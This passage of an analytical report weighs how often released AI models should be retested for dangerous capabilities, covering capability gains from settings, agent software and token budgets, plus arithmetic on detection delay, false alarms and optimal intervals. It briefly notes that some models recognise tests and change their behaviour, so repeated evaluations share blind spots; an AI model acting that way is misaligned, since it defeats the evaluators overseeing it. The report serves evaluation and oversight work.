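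Better tests would still need to be repeated, because a new method does nothing for a released model until somebody uses it on that model. Each large improvement is therefore a reason to test older models again. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to continue with evaluations rather than wait for better tests, and they doubt that improving the tests will be enough so long as testers judge a model only by the behaviour they observe. They would also give outside auditors the same access as the developer's own staff, strengthen security and monitor models for signs of misalignment. Their paper strongly supports the claim that repeated tests share blind spots, but it gives less support to the hope that better tests will remove them.

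### Fix the response first

Some people want to fix companies' response to testing first, because they doubt that companies act on what testers find. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They looked for companies' public responses to outside evaluations and found no specific and proportionate response to 86% of the findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, drawing on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance.

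An argument about the testing interval follows from this fairly easily, although it goes a step beyond their recommendation:

1. A finding reduces harm only if it leads to a fix that works.
2. Companies mostly have no formal duty to answer an outsider's finding or to show that they have fixed the problem.
3. Without such a duty, many of the extra findings from more frequent tests will lead to nothing.
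4. Governments and companies should therefore establish the duty before they spend more on frequent testing.

Suppose that, under a formal system, a government institute finds that a chatbot can plan an attack on a water utility. The institute has a legal right to test the chatbot, so its access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The company must reply within two weeks and block the dangerous help within six. An outside tester then checks that the block works, and the institute returns three months later to see whether an update has undone it. These last two steps are tests, so people who want to improve the response to findings first also need repeated testing, but they would schedule it around the fix.

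Some companies have already imposed duties on themselves. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. But the company judges whether a model has reached the threshold from the evidence as a whole, not from a test score alone. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, concludes that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

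Companies can also rewrite their frameworks when a model approaches a threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. The 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In that version, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, so the revision is not a sign of bad faith. Still, an outside tester who reports a serious finding can't be sure which rules the company will apply to it.

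The argument's weakest assumption is that companies fail to respond because nobody obliges them to. They may have fixed some problems without announcing it, or thought the evidence was poor. Barnett and Thiergart warn that after a worrying result, a company will face pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that the science is too young to justify slowing down. This last excuse is more convincing when the tests are weak, so better tests could improve companies' responses even without a new duty to respond.

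Findings can also do some good before anyone has a duty to respond to them. Barnett and Thiergart think findings can give governments and companies shared evidence to argue from, and help build support for new safety requirements. AISI thinks independent tests encourage companies to do their best on safety. If testers did less until lawmakers created such a duty, lawmakers would have less evidence that it was needed.

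### What divides the four views

Nobody seems to argue outright for testing released models less often. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who are among the most sceptical about what tests can show, want developers to keep running them. Anthropic came closest when it lengthened its testing interval in 2024, but it did so to make the tests more thorough.

The disagreement is mostly about facts, and evidence on three questions would do a lot to settle it:

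- How much more can people do with a released model after a few months, and would its developer notice the change? Large gains that the developer doesn't notice favour a calendar. If most gains arrive with the developer's own updates, triggers are enough.
- When a test misses a dangerous ability, would another test soon afterwards find it? If the second test would usually fail for the same reason, effort should go into the method.
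- Does an earlier finding lead to an earlier fix? If the fix arrives on the same day anyway, faster detection doesn't help until the response improves.

The answer may depend on the danger and on the company. New scaffolds can quickly improve a model's hacking, which would favour testing that ability often. A biology test that relies on written questions may need redesigning more than repeating. Early findings are more useful to a company that fixes problems within days than to one that takes a year.

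Someone could reasonably hold all four views in a moderate form. OpenAI's framework combines frequent automated tests with occasional "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and work by outside experts. The automated tests keep up with new versions, and the deep dives check whether those tests are missing anything. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action when a model's automated scores stay below the level that suggests danger. If the automated tests all miss the same dangerous capability, the scores will stay low and may never lead to the deep dive that would reveal it. OpenAI could fix this by running some deep dives even when the scores are low.

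The views favor different plans when testers have a fixed amount of time. Suppose an institute has 24 staff-weeks a year for one model. It could run a two-week test every month, using all of its time. Or it could run two four-week tests, spend ten weeks designing better tasks and keep six weeks for checking the company's fixes. The monthly plan would be better if the model's usable abilities change quickly, the existing tests detect the change and the company responds promptly. If any of those conditions fails, the other plan would probably do more good.

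## How much a released model changes between tests

A released model's measured ability can rise with better settings, new agent software, a larger computing budget or new weights released under the same name. A scheduled test would detect only some of these gains.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It estimates how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a new tool does as well as a model without it that was trained with five times as much computing power, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to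 train, so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning a model to use one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that a gain on one benchmark doesn't make a model better at everything. Still, they thought a "safety buffer" could be prudent, similar to the margin that the Frontier Model Forum lists as good practice. Researchers have since measured some of these gains directly by running the same model in two ways.

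### Better settings for the same weights

A clear example of a released model scoring far below its ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. The games don't test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official software, and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings.

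The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary. With those settings, the model scored higher and produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a high score because it was testing its own product. But it already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so many customers had a better version than the one the benchmark measured. The same mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities would have given testers a weaker version than ordinary users had from the day of release.

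Testing on a fixed schedule or after each update would not have caught this. A scheduled test with the official software would have given about 13% again, and OpenAI had not changed the model. The company looked into the result because it seemed implausible for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. A developer could have someone check the test setup whenever a model's score on a danger test is surprisingly low given its other abilities.

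### New agent software

On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. That test also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

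These are the best results from each setup, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the "max" level, the second setup raised the score by about 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%. At the "low" level, it raised the score by about 80 points, from 17.5% to 98.0%. This makes it hard for a developer to set a fixed margin for better software, because the right margin depends on how the tester ran the model.

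The difference between the two scores is what a tester with only the standard software would have missed, at launch and in every later test with that software. It doesn't show that Astra improved after release, because no time passed between the two scores. If the better software had appeared after launch, either a test triggered by its publication or a scheduled test that used it could have detected the gain.

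A model can sometimes gain new tools without anyone publishing them. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could execute its own code, and the model built a different set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for finding its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. The developer of such a model can't rely on outside releases to signal when to retest, but it can test the model before allowing it to run code.

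Better software is likely to bring some gain on hacking tests too, though it would be a mistake to expect the 37 points that Astra gained on puzzle games. A long cyberattack also requires a model to remember what it has learned over many steps, and AISI used a similar tool for compressing the record when it gave models large budgets for cyber tasks.

### A larger computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can process in one attempt. Raising that limit can let a model complete much longer tasks in cyber tests. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million.

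*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, given 10 million tokens, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network. When AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Raising the older model's budget tenfold therefore added about six steps, roughly as many as replacing it with Mythos Preview at the larger budget.

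An attacker needs no technical skill and little money to raise the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an attempt at about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens. It also describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could put the model over a capability threshold.

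Falling prices can have the same effect on a released model. If an attacker can afford 10 million tokens per attempt and the price falls by four-fifths, the same money buys 50 million. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The attacker could therefore gain some new abilities without anyone changing the model or building a tool.

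A scheduled test that kept the old limit would miss this. AISI keeps its main series of time horizons at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and says this understates what the models can do. Regular tests are most useful for following a trend when the setup stays the same, but testers need to change it to find out what a determined attacker could achieve.

A price cut could trigger a new test, but measuring the effect of larger budgets before release would be better. Testers can run a model at several budgets and plot how its score rises. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer knows it has only a lower bound and can choose safeguards accordingly. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, and four more would take the budget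 to 800 million. Each new gain therefore costs much more than the last, which limits most attackers even when prices fall.

Extra computing time doesn't help with every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that it raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but didn't meaningfully improve them on a benchmark of defensive security work, where agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had already missed the important clue. AISI also found no gain on a health benchmark, and thinks large budgets help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. Feedback from a biology laboratory takes much longer, so a bigger budget may add less to a model's help with making a virus.

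Spending may also explain part of the rise in real-world vulnerability disclosures after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their own software, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

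The security startup AISLE claims that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, so this doesn't make the small models equal to Mythos Preview. But if the claim is right, people could already use models with part of this ability before Anthropic's announcement gave researchers a reason to check. A rival's impressive result may be one of the better triggers for retesting older models.

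### New weights under an old name

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones in the results AISI reported in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily chance could explain the increase:

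1. Across both checkpoints, 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded.
2. If the checkpoints were equally good, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be as likely as any other 9 to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose them.
3. In 62,120 of those ways, the successes split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6.
4. Dividing the second number by the first gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37.

Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 30% to 60%.

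On Cooling Tower, the newer checkpoint succeeded 3 times and the earlier one never did. Assuming ten attempts for each, the p-value for this difference is about 0.21. An exact test that combines the results from both networks gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger comes from Epoch AI, which combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead. Epoch's index includes AISI's networks, so the two sources overlap, but the newer checkpoint also did very well on several other tests.

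But AISI's first results came from an internal checkpoint that Anthropic had not released, so the improvement was not a change in a released model. According to Epoch AI, the "newer" checkpoint is the version that Anthropic gave its partner companies on 7 April, the day of the announcement. Some readers used those first results to argue that the released model was no better than GPT-5.5.

Testing every six months would have left that mistake in place until October. A rule requiring a test of each new checkpoint would have caught it, provided the testers received the final weights early enough. Anthropic knew which version it was going to release, so it could tell without a fixed schedule that the external testers' results were for a different one.

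Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better example of a product whose weights changed after release. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 general benchmarks, the April 2025 version scored 140.6, the June version 140.3 and the September version 143.2. For scale, Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The September version may have been slightly better than the others, but its interval runs from 134.6 to 150.1, so it could also have been worse. We can't tell how much a model's ability has changed from a new name or new weights. Testing each update would have covered all three versions, whereas a test six months after the April release would have missed the June version and covered the September one about three weeks after its release.

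### How quickly newer models take over

Even a large gain in an old model may not matter much if a stronger one is already on sale. Epoch AI found that 17 models successively led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, holding the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The lead has continued to change, and Globaia, which charts the index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in November 2026.

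OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with an index score of 150, and it led the index for 61 days. A test six months after its release would have fallen on 7 February 2026, two days after the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9. At least six other models had passed GPT-5 by then. The testers could have learned something about GPT-5 but would have learned little about the best help available to an attacker.

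Epoch counts a new leader whenever the top score rises, even if the increase is within the margin of error, and says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads. The index also compares models from all companies on general ability. A company's best model may remain its best for longer than it leads the index, and the best model overall may not be the best at hacking or biology.

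The rapid replacement of leading models still weakens the case for retesting every six months. If developers test every leading model before release, they already test a new leader every couple of months. Most scheduled retests would be of models that others have overtaken, and may find fewer undiscovered capabilities in them. AISI found that older models gained less from large computing budgets than newer ones did.

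Some older models are still worth testing. The strongest model may be out of an attacker's reach, as Mythos Preview was when Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. An attacker would then use the best generally available model, and a new tool for that model would matter more than a small rise in the strongest model's score. Whether a model crosses a capability threshold also doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. If better software enables an old model to help someone build a weapon, the existence of a stronger model doesn't make the old one safe, especially if the stronger one has better safeguards.

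AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. So when a new model is below a threshold, it is reasonable but not always correct to assume that its predecessor is too, since the predecessor may be better at the relevant task.

An older model's abilities may also remain available in other companies' products. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can withdraw, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. By the time a closed model is retested after six months, an open-weight model may have caught up with it. The result could then still be useful as a warning about what other models can do, even if the company has stopped selling its own.

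A company with little time for testing should probably start with the strongest model it sells to the public. When a new method has raised another model's score, the company could then retest its older models, using only the tests on which that method helped.

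## What a shorter interval does to delays and false alarms

A company that retests its released models more often will usually notice sooner when one has crossed a threshold, but it will also have more chances to wrongly flag a model that is below the threshold.

Some simple arithmetic shows how large these effects are. Take a company that sells one chatbot, with these invented numbers:

- In any month there is a 1% chance that somebody outside the company finds a way to take the chatbot over a hacking threshold.
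- The company's test has a sensitivity of 0.8.
- The test flags a chatbot that is below the threshold 5% of the time.
- After a positive result, the company needs three months to get a safeguard working.

### How long a crossing goes unnoticed

Call the testing interval T and the sensitivity s. If each test has the same independent chance of catching a chatbot that is over the threshold, the average detection delay follows in four steps:

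1. The crossing is equally likely to happen on any day between two tests, so the next test is on average T/2 away.
2. That test catches the problem with probability s. If it misses, the company waits another full interval.
3. The average number of misses before the first success is (1 − s)/s, which equals 1/s − 1.
4. The mean detection delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/s − 1), or T(1/s − 1/2).

At a sensitivity of 0.8, the delay is three-quarters of the interval. The last column of the table adds the three-month response lag.

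| Testing interval | Mean detection delay | Mean time without a working safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 2.25 months | 5.25 months |
| 1 month | 0.75 months | 3.75 months |

Moving from six-monthly to monthly tests cuts the detection delay by five-sixths but only halves the time that attackers have the unprotected chatbot. If the company needed a year to respond, that time would fall from 16.5 months to 12.75, a cut of less than a quarter. The extra tests save 3.75 months in both cases, so they prevent the same amount of harm, but much more harm remains when the response is slow.

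The company could get a similar gain by keeping its six-monthly tests and cutting its response lag to two weeks. The total delay would then be 5 months, slightly shorter than with three-monthly tests and the old lag.

It could also make the test more sensitive. If the sensitivity were only 0.4, tests every six months would take 12 months on average to find a crossing. Halving the interval would cut that delay to 6 months, while doubling the sensitivity would cut it to 4.5. Under this formula, doubling a test's sensitivity always saves more time than halving the interval, and the difference is a quarter of the original interval.

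### Misses that repeat

The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching a dangerous ability, even if earlier tests missed it. But a test could also have a sensitivity of 0.8 because it always catches 80% of dangerous abilities and never catches the other 20%. If the first test after a crossing missed it, every later test would too, so one crossing in five would go undiscovered however often the company tested.

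Real tests probably fall in between. If half the misses came from a blind spot that every run shares, the company would never find 10% of crossings. With monthly tests, it would find the rest after about 0.6 months on average. This is lower than the 0.75 months in the table only because the average leaves out the crossings the company never finds. A developer's record of finding problems quickly is therefore weak evidence that it finds most of them.

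One reason successive tests can miss the same capability is that some models recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model that does this in January will probably do it in February too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this problem.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, document another blind spot, this time outside dangerous-capability testing, in reviews of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Reviewers watched recordings of the agent, scored them against a detailed checklist and gave an overall impression out of 10. For a version not yet released, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 within weeks, while the checklist scores barely moved. The checklist didn't cover whatever had gone badly wrong, so filling it in more often would not have helped.

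Engineers who maintain backup equipment have the same problem. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that a standby component's risk of failure drops only partway after each periodic test, because the test doesn't cover every failure mode. The risk from the untested modes keeps growing however often the test is run.

### More tests, more false alarms

If the chatbot stays below the threshold all year and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 9.8% for two tests a year, 18.5% for four and 46% for twelve.

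By the same formula, repeated testing is more likely to find real problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the formula to set an audit budget. If 25% of the items that auditors might check would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But 17 tests of a safe chatbot, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

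To test monthly with no more false alarms than it gets from two tests a year, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.85% per test. It could reach that rate by requiring a higher score for a positive result, but the test would then miss a dangerous capability more often. If the sensitivity fell to 0.5, the mean detection delay with monthly tests would be 1.5 months, still shorter than the 2.25 months from testing every three months at the original cut-off.

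False alarms can also repeat, for example when leaked questions inflate the score on every run. Testing more often then adds few new errors, but doesn't help expose the original error.

A change in the testing method can also cause an error. Two reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's data differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches of interviews. When the stricter one joined, the average score stopped rising, although the agent was still improving. A company that replaced its graders between two tests for dangerous capabilities could wrongly conclude that a model had crossed a danger threshold, or miss a real crossing. Having the old and new graders score some of the same answers would reveal the difference.

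### How far to trust a positive result

Most released models will probably be below any given threshold when somebody tests them, which makes even a fairly accurate test unreliable when it comes back positive. Suppose testers run 1,000 monthly tests on chatbots like the one in the example:

1. About 10 of the chatbots have crossed the threshold since their last test, and the test flags 8 of them.
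2. The other 990 are below the threshold, and the test flags about 50 of those by mistake.
3. Of the 58 positive results, 8 are correct, or about 14%.

With 1,000 six-monthly tests, about 60 chatbots would have crossed since their last test. The test would flag 48 of them, along with 47 of the 940 that had not crossed, so about half of the positive results would be correct. Both calculations leave out crossings that earlier tests missed, and including them would raise the percentages a little. Shortening the interval makes each positive result less likely to be correct, even though the test is no less accurate, because fewer chatbots will have crossed since the last test.

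If six alarms in seven are false, a company's staff may start to assume the next one is too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, list this among the barriers to effective testing. Under a tight deadline, they say, people dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

### Confirming a result before acting on it

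The company can avoid most false alarms by testing again after a positive result and acting only if the second test is also positive. If the errors are independent, a chatbot below the threshold tests positive twice 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With monthly tests, the chance of a false alarm in a year falls from 46% to 3%, and about 72% of confirmed positives are correct.

The second test adds delay because it takes time to run, say two weeks, and because it can miss a real problem. The chance that both tests catch a dangerous chatbot is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Putting 0.64 into the delay formula gives a mean of 1.06 months for monthly tests. The two-week retest brings the total to about 1.6 months, compared with 0.75 without confirmation.

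Monthly testing with a second test to confirm any alarm still beats unconfirmed six-monthly testing, with a delay of 1.6 months instead of 4.5 and a 3% yearly chance of a false alarm instead of 9.8%. This is the strongest case for frequent testing in these calculations, but it depends heavily on the second test being an independent check on the first. That requires new questions, and preferably different testers, rather than another run of the same software.

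A company worried about the extra two weeks could limit the suspect feature while it retests. If the first result was wrong, honest users would lose the feature for two weeks rather than indefinitely.

Outside evaluators often can't confirm their results before a model is released. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks of access or less usually lack the time to re-run failed tests, and that longer access may delay the release. Tests on a model that is already on sale can't delay its release.

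### When to stop a test

Testers can also decide how much testing to do as the results come in. Suppose a tester checks the chatbot's score after every hundred questions and stops as soon as it is significantly above the threshold. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%. This is lower than the rate of about 23% for five independent tests, because each check includes the answers from the earlier ones.

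*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock developed for clinical trials. It applies the same stricter cut-off at every check to keep the overall error rate at 5%. For five checks, the cut-off is about 1.6%. The tester has to fix the maximum number of checks in advance, and the method assumes independent observations.

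This can be combined with several stopping rules. A threshold rule ends the test once the score is above or below the threshold with enough confidence, and a futility rule ends it when further questions are unlikely to reveal a difference that matters. On a public leaderboard of models that handle images and text, Arviv and colleagues cut computation by 80% by stopping when the score was known to within 2.5 points either way.

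Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead use a confidence sequence, a running range for the model's true score that keeps its stated error rate no matter when the tester stops. An ordinary confidence interval is only guaranteed to keep that rate if the number of questions is fixed beforehand.

These rules reduce the work of frequent testing when a model is far from the threshold, because the test ends early. A model close to the threshold needs more questions, which probably adds little delay to an automated benchmark but could add considerable delay to a trial with human participants.

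Testers should be careful about carrying these methods over from one month to the next, because the methods assume that every answer comes from the same model. If somebody publishes a better tool in March, pooling March's answers with those from January and February will dilute the change the tester is looking for.

Other sequential methods look for a change over time, but they need several periods of data to find one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a product that at some point starts to score well on evaluations without serving its users well. Auditing 40% of the releases that had passed on evaluation scores alone detected this change in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 time periods. A cheaper monitor that followed a different signal detected it in only 1.7% of runs.

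### The best interval

Earlier detection has to be worth what the extra tests cost. Suppose that:

- each test costs c;
- the chatbot crosses the threshold at a rate of L times a year;
- while nobody has noticed the crossing, it causes expected harm at a rate of h a year;
- acting on a positive result removes a share e of that harm.

To keep the algebra short, assume for now that the test never misses. The best interval T* then follows:

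1. Testing every T years costs c/T a year.
2. Each crossing goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The harm that earlier action could have removed is therefore L × h × e × T/2 a year.
3. The total is c/T + LheT/2. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second.
4. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives T* = √(2c/(Lhe)).

Suppose a test costs $120,000, the yearly crossing rate is 0.12 (matching the 1% monthly chance), the expected harm is $16 million a year, and acting removes half of it. Then 2c is $240,000 and Lhe is $960,000. Their ratio is 0.25, and its square root is 0.5, so the company should test every six months.

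The answer changes with the share of harm that the company can remove:

| Share of harm removed by acting (e) | Best interval |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 10% | 13.4 months |
| 1% | 3.5 years |
| 0% | No interval is worth paying for |

As e approaches zero, the best interval grows without limit. Zhang and Esposito prove more generally that if the repairs cannot depend on what the evaluation finds, the evaluation has no value, whatever its size or frequency.

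A fixed response lag does not change the best testing interval, because the harm during those three months is the same whether the company tests monthly or yearly. A slow response matters when it keeps an earlier finding from leading to an earlier fix. If the fix has to wait for a scheduled release anyway, finding the problem sooner prevents no harm, and the effective value of e for the time gained is zero.

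### Allowing for imperfect tests

The square-root rule comes from engineering research on machines whose failures stay hidden until somebody inspects them. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) starts with a model that assigns a cost to each inspection and to each unit of time that a failure goes unnoticed, then allows for inspections that miss failures. In this report's notation, the best interval becomes √(2sc/((2 − s)Lhe)). With a sensitivity of 0.8, the six-month interval shortens to 4.9 months, because the company has to make up for the misses.

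That adjustment is right only if the misses are random. If 20% of crossings are of a kind the test can never catch, testing sooner won't prevent any of the harm they cause, so the calculation should leave them out. The test is then worth less to the company, and the best interval lengthens to 6.7 months. The best intervals for two tests with the same sensitivity can therefore differ considerably, depending on why the tests miss crossings.

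The cost of needless safeguards also lengthens the best interval between tests. Suppose acting on a false alarm costs the company and its customers $2 million. At a false-positive rate of 5%, false alarms add an expected $100,000 to the price of each test, and the best interval rises from 6 months to 8.1. If the company confirms positive results before acting on them, the expected cost of false alarms falls to $5,000 per test and the best interval stays close to 6 months.

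### How much weight the formula can bear

The total cost changes slowly near the best interval. In the example, testing every three months or every twelve would cost only 25% more than testing every six. Monthly testing would cost about three times as much, with nearly all of the cost coming from the tests. A company can therefore choose a reasonable interval using rough estimates of the inputs, as long as they aren't far off.

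Those figures are hard to get. Nobody knows the expected harm from an unnoticed hacking ability to within a factor of ten. The best interval would be 19 months if that harm were $1.6 million a year instead of $16 million, and 18 days if it were $1.6 billion. Even for their interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval, because they did not know the cost of a batch of evaluations or the loss from an unreliable agent. An early paper on inspections, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, gives a schedule that limits the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown, but anyone using it must still put a price on the harm.

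The rule also assumes that crossings arrive at a steady rate, but released products may change in jumps. The interviewing agent's reliability changed mostly in a few steps, and one of the largest came in late May, when the company's records showed no update to the product. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation (range 1 to 21 weeks), the company could no longer have told whether a change as big as its largest update had happened. Their result supports some scheduled tests as a backstop, because a trigger based on the company's list of updates would have missed the change in May. It doesn't show that the tests made the agent better, since the company evaluated the agent throughout and there was nothing to compare it with.

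*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends basing the audit schedule on how quickly whatever is being audited changes, and adjusting it for the size of the risk. These two factors are L and h in the formula.

The formula also treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. Many governments would reject that assumption, and doing so would shorten the interval. The formula also assumes that testing is harmless. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis* warns that testing backup systems too often can wear them out or take them out of service when needed. Testing a model doesn't wear out its weights, but it can do damage in other ways.

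### Measuring delay in AI progress

Bova and colleagues model dangers on a scale of severity from 0 to 10, with no calendar time, and order the tests by the severity that each can detect. A sensitivity function, r(y), gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at each severity y. The testers' estimate is the highest severity that any test has detected.

If the model's true level is y_t, the chance that the tests have detected nothing above some lower level ŷ is exp(−∫r(u)du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t. The more sensitive testing there is between those two levels, the smaller that chance. Two measures of failure follow from this:

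- Bias is the average gap between the highest danger detected and the true level.
- Lag is how much further AI advances, on average, between crossing a threshold and somebody detecting the crossing. It leaves out crossings that nobody ever detects.

Bova and colleagues compare a strong testing programme with a weak one in a scenario where the threshold is at level 5 and the detection rate drops to 0.1 at level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. Detection rates of 2 for the strong programme and 0.5 for the weak one between levels 5 and 6 reproduce their results. The strong programme misses the crossing with probability exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 0.09, and the weak one with probability exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 0.41. When the programmes do detect the crossing, the average lag is just under 0.5 for the strong one and 1.27 for the weak one.

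If the threshold lies above the point where testing weakens, both programmes have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The lags are measured in units of AI progress rather than months. A lag of 1.27 is about 15 months if AI takes a year to advance by one unit, but under four months if it takes three months. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false positives. Bova and colleagues also say they could not yet work out r(y) from real evaluation results.

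They assume that a test's result persists as long as the test stays the same, so running it again adds nothing. Only newly built tests, or tests for levels that AI has newly reached, provide information. The delay formula assumes almost the opposite, that repeated tests are independent. For a released model with fixed weights and old tests, their assumption is probably closer to the truth. They also doubt that testing after release will quickly change anyone's view of a model's danger, partly because evaluators must save time for the next model.

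Measuring delay in units of progress does help developers decide how far below the real threshold to set the alarm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes leaving a safety buffer between the two because nobody can run evaluations constantly. Suppose outsiders raise the chatbot's score by two points a month. With six-monthly tests and a three-month response lag, a working safeguard arrives an average of 7.5 months after the score passes the alarm level, so the alarm has to be 15 points below the threshold. With monthly tests, the buffer could be 7.5 points. A shorter interval lets the company use a smaller buffer, and so restrict fewer models that would never have reached the threshold.

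Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to test more often or move the alert level if progress makes its buffer too small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the frequency of testing should not depend on noticing jumps in capability, because by the time the company notices one, it may be too large for the safeguards to handle. A single tool that added 20 points would take the chatbot past either buffer. Monthly tests would then reveal this 3.75 months sooner than six-monthly tests, provided the testers were using the tool.

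## What happens after a positive result

Finding a dangerous ability 3.75 months sooner helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release. Companies seem to work this way with unreleased models, but there is much less evidence that they do so with models already on sale, or when the finding comes from an outsider.

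### How often companies respond to outsiders

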